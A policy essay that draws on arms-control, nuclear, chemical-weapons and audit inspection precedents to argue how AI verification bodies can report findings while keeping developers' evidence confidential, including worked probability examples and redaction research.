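Gertz (1985), in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, used a leaked secret report to describe the private exchange that followed. The American commissioner, General Richard Ellis, said the radar violated the treaty and asked the Soviets to stop building it until the two sides resolved the dispute. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, called the charge groundless and said the radar would track spacecraft. Ellis answered that the radar looked like others the Soviets had themselves identified as early-warning radars,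 that it filled a gap in their coverage, and that from its position it could not follow the launch or landing of Soviet crewed spacecraft.

The rules let the two sides argue in detail but gave them no way to settle the argument. No neutral party could assess Ellis's analysis, and the commission could not send anyone to Siberia to look.

The United States then made its accusation in public. Its evidence came from its own intelligence, so it could do this without disclosing the commission's proceedings. The two countries held a formal review of the treaty in August 1988. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the United States complained that it had been pressing for the radar's removal for more than five years, in the commission and elsewhere. It refused to conclude a new strategic arms agreement while the radar stood.

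The two sides also disputed the wording of public statements. The U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1* includes instructions to the American delegation, which came with drafts of a joint statement and a unilateral one. The delegation was told not to accept language suggesting that the remaining compliance issues were unimportant. If a body can publish only what both sides accept, each side has a reason to prepare its own statement.

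Publicity also made it harder for the Soviets to back down. In the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, they said that American statements had obliged them to respond publicly. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* thought the dispute had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to extract an admission that the Soviets were determined not to make. The Christian Science Monitor's opinion article *What matters at Krasnoyarsk* argued that the two sides should settle the dispute in the commission.

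Ministers eventually settled the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar. The U.S. State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* lists options that the American and Soviet foreign ministers had discussed, such as dismantling the radar and perhaps building a space facility on the site. In September 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised to dismantle it without conditions. The next month his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar "directly and openly" violated the treaty (*Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, Los Angeles Times, 1989). Demolition had begun by May 1990 (*Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, Los Angeles Times, 1990).

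The private channel failed for six years, but publicity alone probably doesn't explain the result. The Soviet Union also had new leaders, who wanted the arms treaty that Washington was withholding. Shevardnadze implied that the military had misled civilian leaders about the radar's purpose. If so, some of the officials who defended it may have believed what they said. Confidential talks make it easier for a delegation to be frank, but they don't help if the delegation doesn't know the truth. A government that speaks for its AI companies could easily be in the same position.

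### New START's public totals and private details

New START, the 2010 strategic arms reduction treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each country to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads and 800 launchers. Unlike the ABM Treaty, it gave each side the right to inspect the other's bases. The two countries also kept a shared database of their forces and notified each other of changes.

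Each country sent a delegation to New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission, which could discuss compliance and make technical changes to the inspection rules. *Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), a fact sheet from the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, explains that the commission's work was confidential unless both sides agreed to release it. But its written agreements and results were not confidential unless the commission decided otherwise. A government therefore needed the other's agreement to keep a written result secret, whereas in the Standing Consultative Commission it only had to withhold its consent to release.

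The published results could be very technical. In the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *New START BCC Plenary Statements (from BCC VI)* (2013), the two sides agreed that a submarine missile's identifying number could appear on a sign attached to a stand or cone next to the launcher's hatch. The commission's *Decision on the Number of Launches of ICBMs and SLBMs* (2012) committed each country to share flight-test data from one launch. Readers of such documents could learn what the commission had decided, but not what either side had first asked for or what else they had disagreed about.

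Article VII of the treaty sorted the data by how much harm its release might do:

- Either country could publish the total numbers of deployed missiles and bombers, warheads and launchers.
- Each country could publish anything it liked about its own forces.
- Other data that the countries obtained under the treaty could come out only if the commission agreed. The article specifically protected geographic coordinates, the unique identifiers of individual weapons and diagrams of sites.

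Inspectors used the private details to test the public totals. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how they could choose one missile at short notice and count its warheads. The host could cover the re-entry vehicles that carried the warheads, as long as inspectors could still see how many there were. This let inspectors confirm a declared number without learning anything about a warhead's design.

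The system depended on both countries continuing to take part. Russia barred American inspectors from its bases in August 2022 and postponed a session of the commission that autumn. It suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. That May the United States published its own totals, including 1,419 deployed warheads. It did not need Russian consent to do so, but Russia could no longer send inspectors to check the figures. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a binding replacement.

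### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has its own inspectors, so a country doesn't have to rely on a rival's intelligence service or reveal its plants to that rival. A Board of Governors from 35 countries oversees the inspectors. Most countries that have renounced nuclear weapons accept inspections under a standard agreement based on a 1972 model text.

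Both of the agency's founding texts protect commercial secrets. The statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn in their work, and the model agreement requires the agency to take "every precaution" to protect them. The agency may give information about a particular country to the Board and to staff who need it for their duties. It may publish summaries of the nuclear material it monitors only if the Board decides to do so and the countries concerned agree.

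The model agreement also lets a country keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, provided that inspectors can return to examine it. The country may refuse an individual inspector, though repeated refusals that obstruct inspections can go before the Board.

If inspectors find a discrepancy, they normally ask the country to explain it first. The director general can take an unresolved case to the Board, which discusses it in private. The Board can find a country in breach of its agreement and report it to the UN Security Council. An inspected government therefore cannot veto the finding, although it has considerable control over how much of the underlying data the public sees.

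Each year the agency reports on its work in two versions. Its Safeguards Implementation Report, which is restricted to governments, covers problems and inspection results in detail. A much shorter Safeguards Statement is public. In the statement, the agency may conclude that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use in countries that have given inspectors broader rights, while for countries with only the standard agreement it concludes that *declared* material did. A published finding about AI could similarly specify whether it covers all of a developer's training compute or only the compute it declared.

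The difference matters because Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared material. After the programme was discovered, the agency drew up an Additional Protocol in 1997, under which a country gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

#### Inspecting centrifuges without seeing them

Centrifuge plants enrich uranium by raising its share of the isotope uranium-235. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons use about 90 per cent. The same centrifuges can produce both. Their design is a valuable commercial secret and would also help a country build weapons.

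Inspectors can learn a lot from what enters and leaves the plant. They calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Suppose a plant with no opening stock receives 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains 711 kg of uranium-235. It produces 10.85 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, containing 488 kg of uranium-235, and is left with 89.15 tonnes at 0.25 per cent, containing 223 kg. These add up to 711 kg, so nothing is missing. Inspectors can establish this by weighing cylinders and taking samples, without entering the centrifuge hall.

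But the sum would also balance if the operator secretly brought in extra uranium, enriched it and took it away. To rule this out, inspectors had to see the hall. From 1980 to 1983, the Hexapartite Safeguards Project worked out how they could. Its members were the countries then developing centrifuges (Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany) and inspectors from the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear agency. Because the same rules would apply to all of the countries, no company would have to reveal more than its competitors.

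They agreed on a few unannounced visits a year, four to twelve for a plant of moderate size. The operator had to admit inspectors to the hall within two hours of their request. Inside, inspectors could check the pipes for changes and take measurements on them. The operator had time to put away drawings and cover sensitive parts, but not to reconnect hundreds of centrifuges arranged to make weapons material.

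Brazil tested this approach at its Resende plant in 2004. It had hidden the centrifuges behind panels, which it said it needed to protect technology its navy had developed. Some outsiders suspected it wanted to conceal where the design came from. The IAEA would not accept the arrangement without seeing more. Late that year the two sides agreed that Brazil could keep the centrifuges covered but inspectors could see the pipes and valves running to and from them.

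The compromise worked because inspectors could see the evidence they needed without seeing the commercial secret. A rotor's performance is valuable to a competitor but doesn't show whether Brazil is making weapons material. The connections between centrifuges help show that, and they are much less valuable commercially. Outsiders still had to take the agency's word that inspectors could see enough, since the details of the arrangement stayed confidential.

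### The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons

Chemical inspectors must enter far more private businesses than nuclear inspectors do, because ordinary factories make many chemicals that could also go into weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and includes an annex on confidentiality.

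All member states belong to the organisation's conference, and 41 of them sit on its Executive Council. A separate secretariat employs the inspectors. Under the Confidentiality Annex, a member can designate information it supplies as confidential, and the director general can protect other information whose release might do damage. Members routinely receive each other's declarations to judge compliance, and must handle them according to each one's level of secrecy. The organisation may publish general information under rules set by its members, or specific information with the consent of the country it concerns.

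Each inspector signs a secrecy agreement that lasts for five years after the job ends. A special commission can consider disputes between a member and the organisation over leaks. However, the organisation accepts no liability for breaches by its staff, so a company that lost a trade secret this way might have trouble recovering its losses.

#### Where managed access came from

In 1984 the United States proposed letting chemical weapons inspectors visit almost any site in another country at short notice. Such visits could have exposed unrelated military and commercial secrets. In the late 1980s Britain staged practice inspections at its own sensitive sites to see how much it could safely show. These exercises did much to establish managed access, in which inspectors work under agreed limits that protect secrets unrelated to compliance.

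The convention describes the technique in its rules for challenge inspections, which one member can request if it suspects another. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of visiting all of them. In exceptional cases it may admit only one inspector to part of a site. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern another way.

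That duty keeps managed access from becoming an excuse for concealment, because a host that covers a machine must find another way to show that the machine is harmless. Random selection also prevents the host from choosing which buildings are inspected. But nobody has tested these rules in a real challenge inspection, because no member requested one in the convention's first quarter-century. Practice exercises may not show how a host would behave if it had something to hide.

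#### Software that reports only what the treaty covers

A chemical sample is harder to cover than a machine because it may contain traces of everything a factory makes, including products the company hasn't announced.

Inspectors often analyse samples with a gas chromatograph, which separates the chemicals, and a mass spectrometer, which breaks their molecules into fragments whose pattern helps identify each chemical. Software called AMDIS, which the US standards agency NIST developed, separates overlapping signals and compares the patterns with a library. In its "blinded" mode, it shows inspectors only the chemicals that match a library of those relevant to the convention. It discards the rest of the data, much as the warhead devices reduce their measurements to a red or green light.

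A blinded search can find only the chemicals in its library. Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, but Novichok agents were not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists until 2020. Before then, a search limited to those lists would have missed them, even though the convention prohibits any toxic chemical used as a weapon.

Governments can add their own restrictions. American law forbids inspectors to send samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad. This protects companies but prevents the organisation from confirming a disputed result in its usual network of foreign laboratories.

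#### The leaks over Douma

An investigation in Syria strained the rules on confidential deliberation more than any factory inspection had. In March 2019 an OPCW team reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, in the town of Douma the year before. Two months later an internal engineering assessment leaked that questioned whether the gas cylinders found at the scene had fallen from an aircraft. Leaks of internal emails followed.

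Russia and Syria used the documents to attack the report. The organisation commissioned an investigation, which concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors had breached their duty of confidentiality. The director general said the evidence did not support their views. In January 2023 a separate OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders.

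An inspection body needs to be able to discard a weak draft without publishing it, or its staff will be reluctant to put doubts in writing. But the published report did not mention this disagreement, so most readers first heard of it from people trying to discredit the organisation. A short public account of the dissent and the reasons for rejecting it would probably have done less damage. Such an account could have been written without revealing commercial secrets, though it might not have satisfied Russia.

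### The American audit regulator

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Its inspectors read an audit firm's working papers and question its staff to find out whether the firm had enough evidence for its opinion. They don't redo the audit. Of the four precedents, PCAOB inspection is the closest to checking a safety evaluation, because the evidence is mostly records and professional judgement.

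The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the largest audit firms every year and most others at least once every three years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's five members and oversees its work. A firm can comment on a draft inspection report, and its response usually appears with the final version. The firm can also ask the SEC to review certain findings it disputes. Documents prepared for the inspection are confidential and generally can't be obtained in private lawsuits, though the board can share them with the SEC and some other authorities.

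#### Twelve months to fix a problem in private

The public part of a PCAOB inspection report describes audits in which the firm fell short, without naming the clients. A second part, private at first, contains criticisms of the firm's quality control, meaning its systems for training, supervising and checking its auditors. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the board, these criticisms stay private if the firm addresses them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report. Otherwise the board publishes them.

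The rule gives the firm a strong reason to fix the problem, and it may make staff more willing to discuss weaknesses with inspectors. Unlike either country in the 1972 commission, the firm cannot prevent publication by withholding consent. But investors may rely for a year on a firm whose systems the board considers defective, and they never learn what was wrong if the firm then satisfies the board.

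The delay can be much longer than a year. In October 2011 the board published its private criticisms of Deloitte, from a 2007 inspection and a report issued in May 2008. It had never before published such criticisms of one of the four largest firms. By then, investors had gone without the information for more than three years, and many of the audits were of little current interest.

#### Opening Chinese audit firms

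For years China refused to let the PCAOB fully inspect audit firms there, citing sovereignty and state secrets. In 2020 Congress passed a law that threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if China kept refusing. The PCAOB signed a protocol with Chinese regulators in August 2022.

According to the PCAOB, the protocol let it choose firms and audits without consulting the Chinese authorities, see complete, unredacted working papers, keep the information it needed and interview any relevant staff. Inspectors could view some personal data but not copy it. China's securities regulator emphasised that the PCAOB would obtain documents through Chinese authorities and that Chinese officials would take part in the interviews. Both descriptions could be accurate, but staff may have spoken less freely with officials in the room.

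More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting two firms. The board announced in December 2022 that it had obtained complete access, and published its reports in May 2023. It found serious deficiencies in all four audits it reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and in three of four at PwC Hong Kong. For comparison, its staff estimated that about 40 per cent of all audits it reviewed in 2022 had such deficiencies.

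Eight audits are far too few to establish a deficiency rate for Chinese firms, and the board tends to choose riskier audits. A deficiency also means only that the auditor lacked sufficient evidence, so the company's accounts may still be accurate. Still, the reports were useful because they gave the public a negative finding about firms in a rival country without naming clients or releasing their documents.

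The PCAOB's access had an important gap, because it would have no continuing reason to inspect new audits of a company that had left the New York Stock Exchange. Days before the two sides signed the protocol, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the exchange. An AI agreement could lose its most sensitive cases in the same way if a developer could avoid inspection by moving a model out of scope.

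#### The board's position in 2026

The PCAOB still exists, but the SEC has replaced most of its leadership. A 2025 House bill would have abolished the board and given its duties to the SEC, but the provision was removed in the Senate. SEC chair Paul Atkins forced out the PCAOB's chair in July 2025. In January 2026 the SEC appointed Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner of the audit firm Ernst & Young, and three other new members (Ho, 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*).

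Accounting Today's *SEC OKs slimmer budget and salaries for PCAOB* reports that the PCAOB's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, down 9.4 per cent, and that its chair's pay fell by 52 per cent. The budget is still several times that of the UK AI Security Institute.

Logothetis, the US audit board's chair, wants inspectors to use audit firms' internal assessments to decide which clients and accounts deserve more attention, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). He said this could let the board inspect more audits. Relying on these assessments could also steer inspectors away from problems a firm has missed or played down, so they would still need to choose some audits independently.

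A new standard for audit firms' quality control is due to take effect on 15 December 2026. After firms complained that parts of it were too burdensome, PCAOB Chairman Logothetis said he planned to modify it without delaying that date, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors*.

*Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports that Atkins told senators in February that access to China would be one of the board's main issues. Inspectors gained access in 2022, but an inspection body has to keep obtaining it.

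### What would carry over to AI

Some of these rules work because inspectors examine objects that are hard to move, copy or alter quickly. Others mainly govern people and documents, and could apply to software with fewer changes.

| Rule | Why it works where it began | AI chips | Models and test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count objects and publish totals (New START) | Missiles are large, and each has an identifying number | Suits a count of chips, but not how operators use them | Poor fit, because anyone who holds a model can copy the file |
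| Visit at short notice (centrifuge plants) | Operators cannot rebuild the pipework in two hours | Suits checks of cables and numbers | Poor fit without reliable logs, because an operator can stop a job in seconds |
| Cover what is irrelevant (managed access) | Inspectors can often tell which parts matter | Good fit | Partial fit, because the secret may be the evidence |
| Report only listed findings (blinded chemical analysis) | Members have agreed which chemicals matter | Suits a search for one kind of job | Suits narrow tests, but misses dangers nobody listed |
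| Keep criticisms private until a deadline (PCAOB) | Firms can repair their procedures | Good fit for security weaknesses | Good fit, with a much shorter deadline |

The older arms control methods are best suited to chips. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that verifiable controls are easier for chips because they are physical objects. Two countries could privately exchange the serial numbers and locations of their chips and publish only national totals, much as the United States and Russia did with missiles under New START. Inspectors could choose a site and count the chips there.

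Inspectors would learn less from counting chips than from counting warheads, though. A missile with three warheads on the day of the inspection probably had three the day before, but an operator can switch a chip from answering customers' questions to training a forbidden model within minutes. To find out how a chip was used last week, inspectors would need records that the operator couldn't alter, such as the hashes in Shavit's scheme. Publishing a developer's compute total is also riskier, because it gives some indication of a model's size, whereas the number of warheads reveals nothing about how to build one.

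The United States could discuss the Krasnoyarsk radar publicly because it had detected the radar with its own intelligence. Such intelligence would help less with AI. Harack and colleagues note that states can follow the broad growth of each other's data centres and power supplies from outside, but cannot reliably learn the details of each other's computing. If a country learned of an illegal training run only through a confidential inspection, a rule requiring mutual consent for disclosure could prevent it from telling anyone.

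For software and test results, the most useful models are the PCAOB and the IAEA's rules on documents. Inspectors could choose which evaluations to examine, read complete records on the developer's premises and publish failures without revealing the test questions. The developer could have a fixed period to correct a weakness before the body described it publicly. The PCAOB's twelve months would be too long at the pace of AI releases, so 60 or 90 days might be more reasonable, with earlier disclosure if the danger was immediate.

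The main obstacle is deciding what inspectors need to see. At Resende, they knew they needed to see the pipes but not the rotors. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, look for ways to turn governance goals into concrete, checkable claims, which would help make a similar distinction for AI. The distinction is already fairly clear when inspectors are verifying the number of chips in a building. But nobody can yet say with confidence which parts of a model or its training could safely stay hidden from an inspector checking a claim that the model has no tendency to deceive.

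## How much a finding still shows when the evidence stays secret

A developer can hide part of its model from inspectors, or it can show them everything and forbid them to describe what they saw. The public may read the same finding in both cases, such as "we found no violation", but it is much stronger evidence if the inspectors saw everything. To judge a finding, a reader has to know whether the evidence was kept from the inspectors or only from the public.

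### Four restrictions

| Restriction | Example | What it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what inspectors see | They cannot enter one of the data centres | The check itself |
| Limits on what they may say | They publish a verdict but not the compute total | What outsiders can learn from the check |
| Secrecy about the criteria | Outsiders don't know what counted as a pass | Outsiders' grasp of what the verdict means |
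| Secrecy about the limits | The report doesn't mention the closed data centre | Outsiders' sense of how far to trust the verdict |

Limits on what inspectors can see do the most lasting damage, because even the inspectors don't know what they missed. Publishing all their notes a year later would reveal nothing about a data centre they couldn't enter. Limits on publication don't weaken the check itself, and a regulator with a right to the full report loses nothing. It is therefore usually better to show inspectors a secret and bar them from publishing it than to hide it from them. The main exception is a secret that the developer's government doesn't trust the inspectors to keep.

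Some secrecy about criteria is reasonable, since the developer shouldn't know the test questions or the visit schedule in advance. But a body can publish the rule it applied, the kinds of behaviour it tested and the pass mark without revealing either. The White House framework is unpublished, so this sort of information is missing there too.

Secrecy about the limits of a body's checks is the hardest restriction to justify, because the body can say that it did not enter one of five data centres without describing what is inside. METR's agreement with Anthropic and Apollo's agreement with OpenAI already let the evaluators disclose such gaps.

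### A clean finding with full and restricted access

The following figures are an illustration and don't describe real developers. Suppose a verification body inspects 1,000 developers, of which 100 have broken a compute limit. Before the inspection, a reader should put the chance of a violation at 10 per cent for each developer. With full access, inspectors detect 90 per cent of violations and wrongly accuse 5 per cent of the developers that complied. They therefore clear 10 violators and 855 compliant developers, and the chance that a cleared developer broke the limit is

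10 ÷ (10 + 855) ≈ 1.2 per cent.

Now suppose that developers can close some sites to inspectors, and that this reduces the detection rate to 40 per cent. Inspectors miss 60 violators instead of 10, and the chance becomes

60 ÷ (60 + 855) ≈ 6.6 per cent.

The clean finding still lowers the reader's estimate of the risk from the initial 10 per cent, but the remaining risk is between five and six times as high as with full access.

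Stopping the inspectors from publishing their evidence changes neither number. A reader who knows that the inspectors had full access, and trusts them, can put the chance at 1.2 per cent after seeing only the word "compliant". The weakness is that this estimate depends on trust, because outsiders who cannot see any evidence cannot check that the detection rate is 90 per cent.

A reader who doesn't know that a cleared developer closed some sites will put the chance at 1.2 per cent, when the right figure is 6.6. If readers know that half of all inspections were restricted, but not which ones, they will put it at about 3.9 per cent for every cleared developer. That is too low for developers that closed sites and too high for those that opened everything, so an open developer has good reason to want the restrictions on each inspection published.

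Violators probably restrict access more often than compliant developers do, although the example so far assumes equal rates. If 60 per cent of violators close sites but only 20 per cent of compliant developers do, a quarter of the developers with closed sites are violators. A clean finding lowers the chance of a violation at one of these developers to about 17 per cent, which is still above the reader's initial 10 per cent. Readers could not draw this inference if a treaty or statute set the same limits for everyone, which is an argument for general rules on access over terms that each developer negotiates for itself.

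Secret criteria can mislead readers in a similar way. Suppose a reader worries about every training run above the limit, but the body counted only runs within a single data centre, which make up half of the violations. For that reader, the detection rate is at most 45 per cent, and the chance of a violation after a clean finding is still about 6 per cent.

Accusations need more published evidence than clean findings do. In this example, inspectors with full access accuse 90 violators and 45 compliant developers, so a third of their accusations are false. With restricted access, they accuse the same 45 compliant developers but only 40 violators, so more than half of their accusations are false. If a body publishes only "violation found", outsiders cannot tell which accusations are false.

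### What repeated yes-or-no answers reveal

A body that publishes only whether a developer's compute was above some threshold reveals little with a single answer. But someone who can choose a new threshold after each answer can soon work out the total.

Suppose a rival knows only that a developer's compute total lies between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. The true figure is 3.8 × 10^25, the same as for Llama 3.1 405B. The rival always asks about the geometric mean of the remaining range, which is the square root of the product of its lower and upper bounds.

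| Question: is the total above … | Answer | Remaining range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 × 10^26? | No | 1.00 × 10^25 to 1.00 × 10^26 |
| 3.16 × 10^25? | Yes | 3.16 × 10^25 to 1.00 × 10^26 |
| 5.62 × 10^25? | No | 3.16 × 10^25 to 5.62 × 10^25 |
| 4.22 × 10^25? | No | 3.16 × 10^25 to 4.22 × 10^25 |
| 3.65 × 10^25? | Yes | 3.65 × 10^25 to 4.22 × 10^25 |

After five answers, the top of the range is only about 15 per cent above the bottom. In general, after k answers the top divided by the bottom is

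(10^27 ÷ 10^25)^(1/2^k) = 100^(1/2^k),

which is about 1.155 for k = 5 and 1.005 for k = 10. The inspectors' own measurement may be no more precise than the first of these, since the two ways of counting Llama's compute differ by 10 to 25 per cent. A rival that also knew how many tokens the developer had used could estimate the number of parameters equally closely.

The remedy is to fix the thresholds before any developer declares anything. If the body answers only about 10^25 and 10^26, the rival in the example learns only that the total lies between them, however often it asks. Even five fixed thresholds, each the same multiple of the one before, would leave a range whose top was more than twice its bottom.

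The limit also has to apply to all the bodies that question the same developer. If three regulators each publish an answer about a different threshold, a rival can combine the answers. Inspectors may need to ask an extra question when something looks wrong, but they can ask it in private and publish only the agreed answers. The body must decide whether to refuse a question without regard to what the answer would be, because otherwise a refusal would reveal the answer.

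Dates can leak information even when thresholds are fixed. If a body announces the dates on which a run passed 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and they are 90 days apart, readers can work out that the developer performed 9 × 10^25 FLOP in between. That is an average of 10^24 a day, or about what 29,000 H100s can do at 40 per cent utilisation. Publishing all answers on fixed dates, such as the end of each quarter, would hide most of this.

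### Why silence isn't always bad news

A developer that objects to publication might keep a finding secret. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each gave reasons to think this wouldn't help much, because an audience should read silence as bad news. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) sets out the reasoning. The company with the best information discloses it, so the audience concludes that the silent companies have something worse. The company with the second-best information then discloses too, to set itself apart, and this continues until every company has disclosed.

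The argument holds only if disclosure is free and truthful and the audience knows that the company has something to disclose. Those conditions often aren't met. The article points out that defendants often stay silent and that politicians don't always release their tax returns.

Trade secrets make disclosure costly. Zhu's *Verrecchia (1983)* explains a model in which publishing a result also gives competitors something useful. If a company withholds its result, traders cannot tell whether the result is bad or just not good enough to justify the cost of publishing. For example, suppose companies' results are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publishing costs the equivalent of 20 points. A company publishes only if its result minus 20 is higher than the average result of the silent companies. Everyone below 40 then stays silent, and the average among them is 20, so a company with a result of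 35 looks the same to traders as one with a result of 5.

In the model, the cost of disclosure doesn't depend on what the company has to disclose. That assumption seems doubtful for AI. A developer with an unusually efficient training method may have an excellent compliance record and also the most to lose by disclosing it.

When compliant developers keep their reports secret, silence becomes weaker evidence of a violation, and so less risky for other developers. Suppose that, in the earlier inspection example, inspectors have full access and developers block every adverse finding. If developers allow all clean findings to be published, two-thirds of the developers with no published finding are violators. If they also block a fifth of clean findings to protect real secrets, that share falls to about 30 per cent. If they block half, it falls to about 17 per cent.

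People may also fail to infer that withheld information is unfavourable when there is no innocent reason to withhold it. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player had information and chose whether to disclose it to another. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the uninformed players weren't sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they received repeated feedback. Readers of AI safety reports get very little feedback, because they rarely find out what was redacted.

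### Evidence from companies that redact their contracts

American companies have faced a similar choice for decades. The SEC requires them to publish important contracts but lets them redact details that would help competitors and that investors don't need. SMU's *Redacted* (2023) gives the example of a supply agreement for aloe vera gel, with prices, quantities and specifications of the ingredients. Until 2019, a company had to send the SEC the missing text and explain why it should stay secret. Since then, companies have been able to redact without asking first, but they must still mark the redactions.

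Markets do seem to penalize companies for this secrecy. *Redacted Disclosure* (Verrecchia and Weber, 2006) examined the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which dealers buy and sell a share. Part of that gap protects dealers against customers who know more than they do. When companies redacted contracts, that part grew, investors traded the shares less, and the market could absorb only smaller orders at a given price. The evidence is fairly narrow. *Nondisclosure and analyst behavior* (Fei, 2019) describes the sample as a limited set of small firms from 2001.

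*Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone 2016) summarises a larger study, by Boone, Ioannis Floros and Shane Johnson, of 2,199 companies that first sold shares to the public between 1996 and 2011. About 40 per cent redacted at least one important contract. On the first day of trading, shares rose on average about 21 per cent above the offer price. After allowing for other causes, the rise was about seven percentage points larger for companies that had redacted than for those that had not. For a company raising $100 million, the extra seven points amount to about $7 million that investors were ready to pay a day later but the company did not receive.

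Many of these companies seem to have had real secrets. Over the next three years they were more profitable than others in their industries, and their sales grew faster. Their share prices were more volatile for company-specific reasons, but this difference disappeared by the fourth year, as investors saw how the businesses performed.

Other companies use redactions to hide bad news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?* describes how Dichu Bao, Yongtae Kim and Lixin Su used investors' bets that a share price would fall as a sign that managers had bad news. Companies asked to redact more often in the quarter after such bets were unusually high. Those requests tended to precede poor results, while requests made when the bets were low tended to precede good results. A redaction can therefore hide either a valuable secret or an embarrassing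 one. The link with bad news was stronger where companies faced less risk of lawsuits and less monitoring by large investors.

Less official checking probably encourages more redaction. *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?* (Thompson, Urcan and Yoon, 2022) found that after a company filed a redacted contract, its share price took longer to reflect new information and insiders traded more. After the SEC reduced its oversight in 2019, companies redacted more often, and insider trading rose more after a redacted filing. The researchers conclude that at least some of the redacted information mattered to investors, although the rules allow companies to redact only information that doesn't.

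Some companies withhold information without disclosing that they have done so. Saavedra (2023), in *Do firms follow the SEC's confidential treatment protocols?*, examined loan agreements and counted one as redacted if the company had asked to withhold information or had put some of the lender's fees in a separate, unpublished document. Almost 73 per cent met this definition, but under 1 per cent mentioned a request to the SEC. In seven fee letters he obtained, the hidden fees came to an estimated 1.11 per cent of the loan a year, about two-fifths of the average interest margin in his sample. He chose loans to borrowers who need closer monitoring, so the 73 per cent may not hold for loans in general. Some companies may have split up their documents legally, but a reader of most of these agreements still would not have known how much was missing.

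Companies that keep more secrets may also say more about other matters. Glaeser (2018), in *The Effects of Proprietary Information on Corporate Disclosure and Transparency*, used the fact that American states adopted a uniform trade secrets law at different times. He found that companies that came to rely more on trade secrets disclosed less about them and volunteered more about everything else, but were less transparent overall. Li, Lin and Zhang (2018), in *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure*, also found that companies revealed less about who their customers were after state courts strengthened protection for trade secrets. A long safety report is therefore weak evidence that a developer has been open about the parts that matter.

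#### How far these studies apply to AI

The finding that redaction has mixed motives is the most likely to apply to AI developers, because they also have both valuable secrets and results they would prefer to hide. The effect of weaker oversight may well apply to them too, which would be a reason to make developers justify each redaction to someone who can read the original.

A company that redacts information before selling shares loses money within a day, which discourages needless redaction. That penalty probably won't carry over to AI developers, who may lose nothing by redacting a safety report because much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on other people. Investors also find out within a few years whether a secretive company was a good business, whereas outsiders may never find out whether a developer's redacted evaluation was sound, particularly if it concerned a rare catastrophe.

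There are also far too few frontier developers to repeat this research on them. Boone and her colleagues compared hundreds of companies that redacted with many more that did not. With perhaps a dozen developers, nobody could estimate how often a redaction hides bad news.

However, a verification body's inspectors, unlike these investors, may have read the hidden passage and can say whether it changes the conclusion. Fei found that more financial analysts followed companies that redacted, and that investors gave the analysts' views more weight relative to the companies' own. But the analysts' forecasts for these companies were less accurate than forecasts for similar companies that did not redact. Outside experts who lack the evidence can make up for only part of what is missing, so it matters that at least one independent reader has seen all of it.

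### What a finding has to state

A finding can omit most of the evidence and still be useful, provided that it includes at least six things:

1. The claim: which rule, threshold, models, sites and dates the finding covers, and whether it applies to all of the developer's compute or only to what it declared.
2. The access: what inspectors examined, who chose it, how much notice the developer had, and what it refused to show.
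3. The reliability of the method: roughly how often it would detect a violation of a given size, and how often it would accuse someone falsely.
4. The result, with "could not tell" as a possible answer separate from "no violation found".
5. The redactions: what kind of information is missing, who asked for its removal, on what grounds, and whether it affects the conclusion.
6. The body's independence: who paid for the work, who could change the text, and whether any inspector disagreed.

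The method's reliability will be the hardest detail to supply. A body could measure it by planting false records in practice inspections and counting how many its staff found. For a claim about a model's tendency to deceive, a credible number may be impossible to give, and the body should say so in its finding so that readers don't assume the check was reliable.

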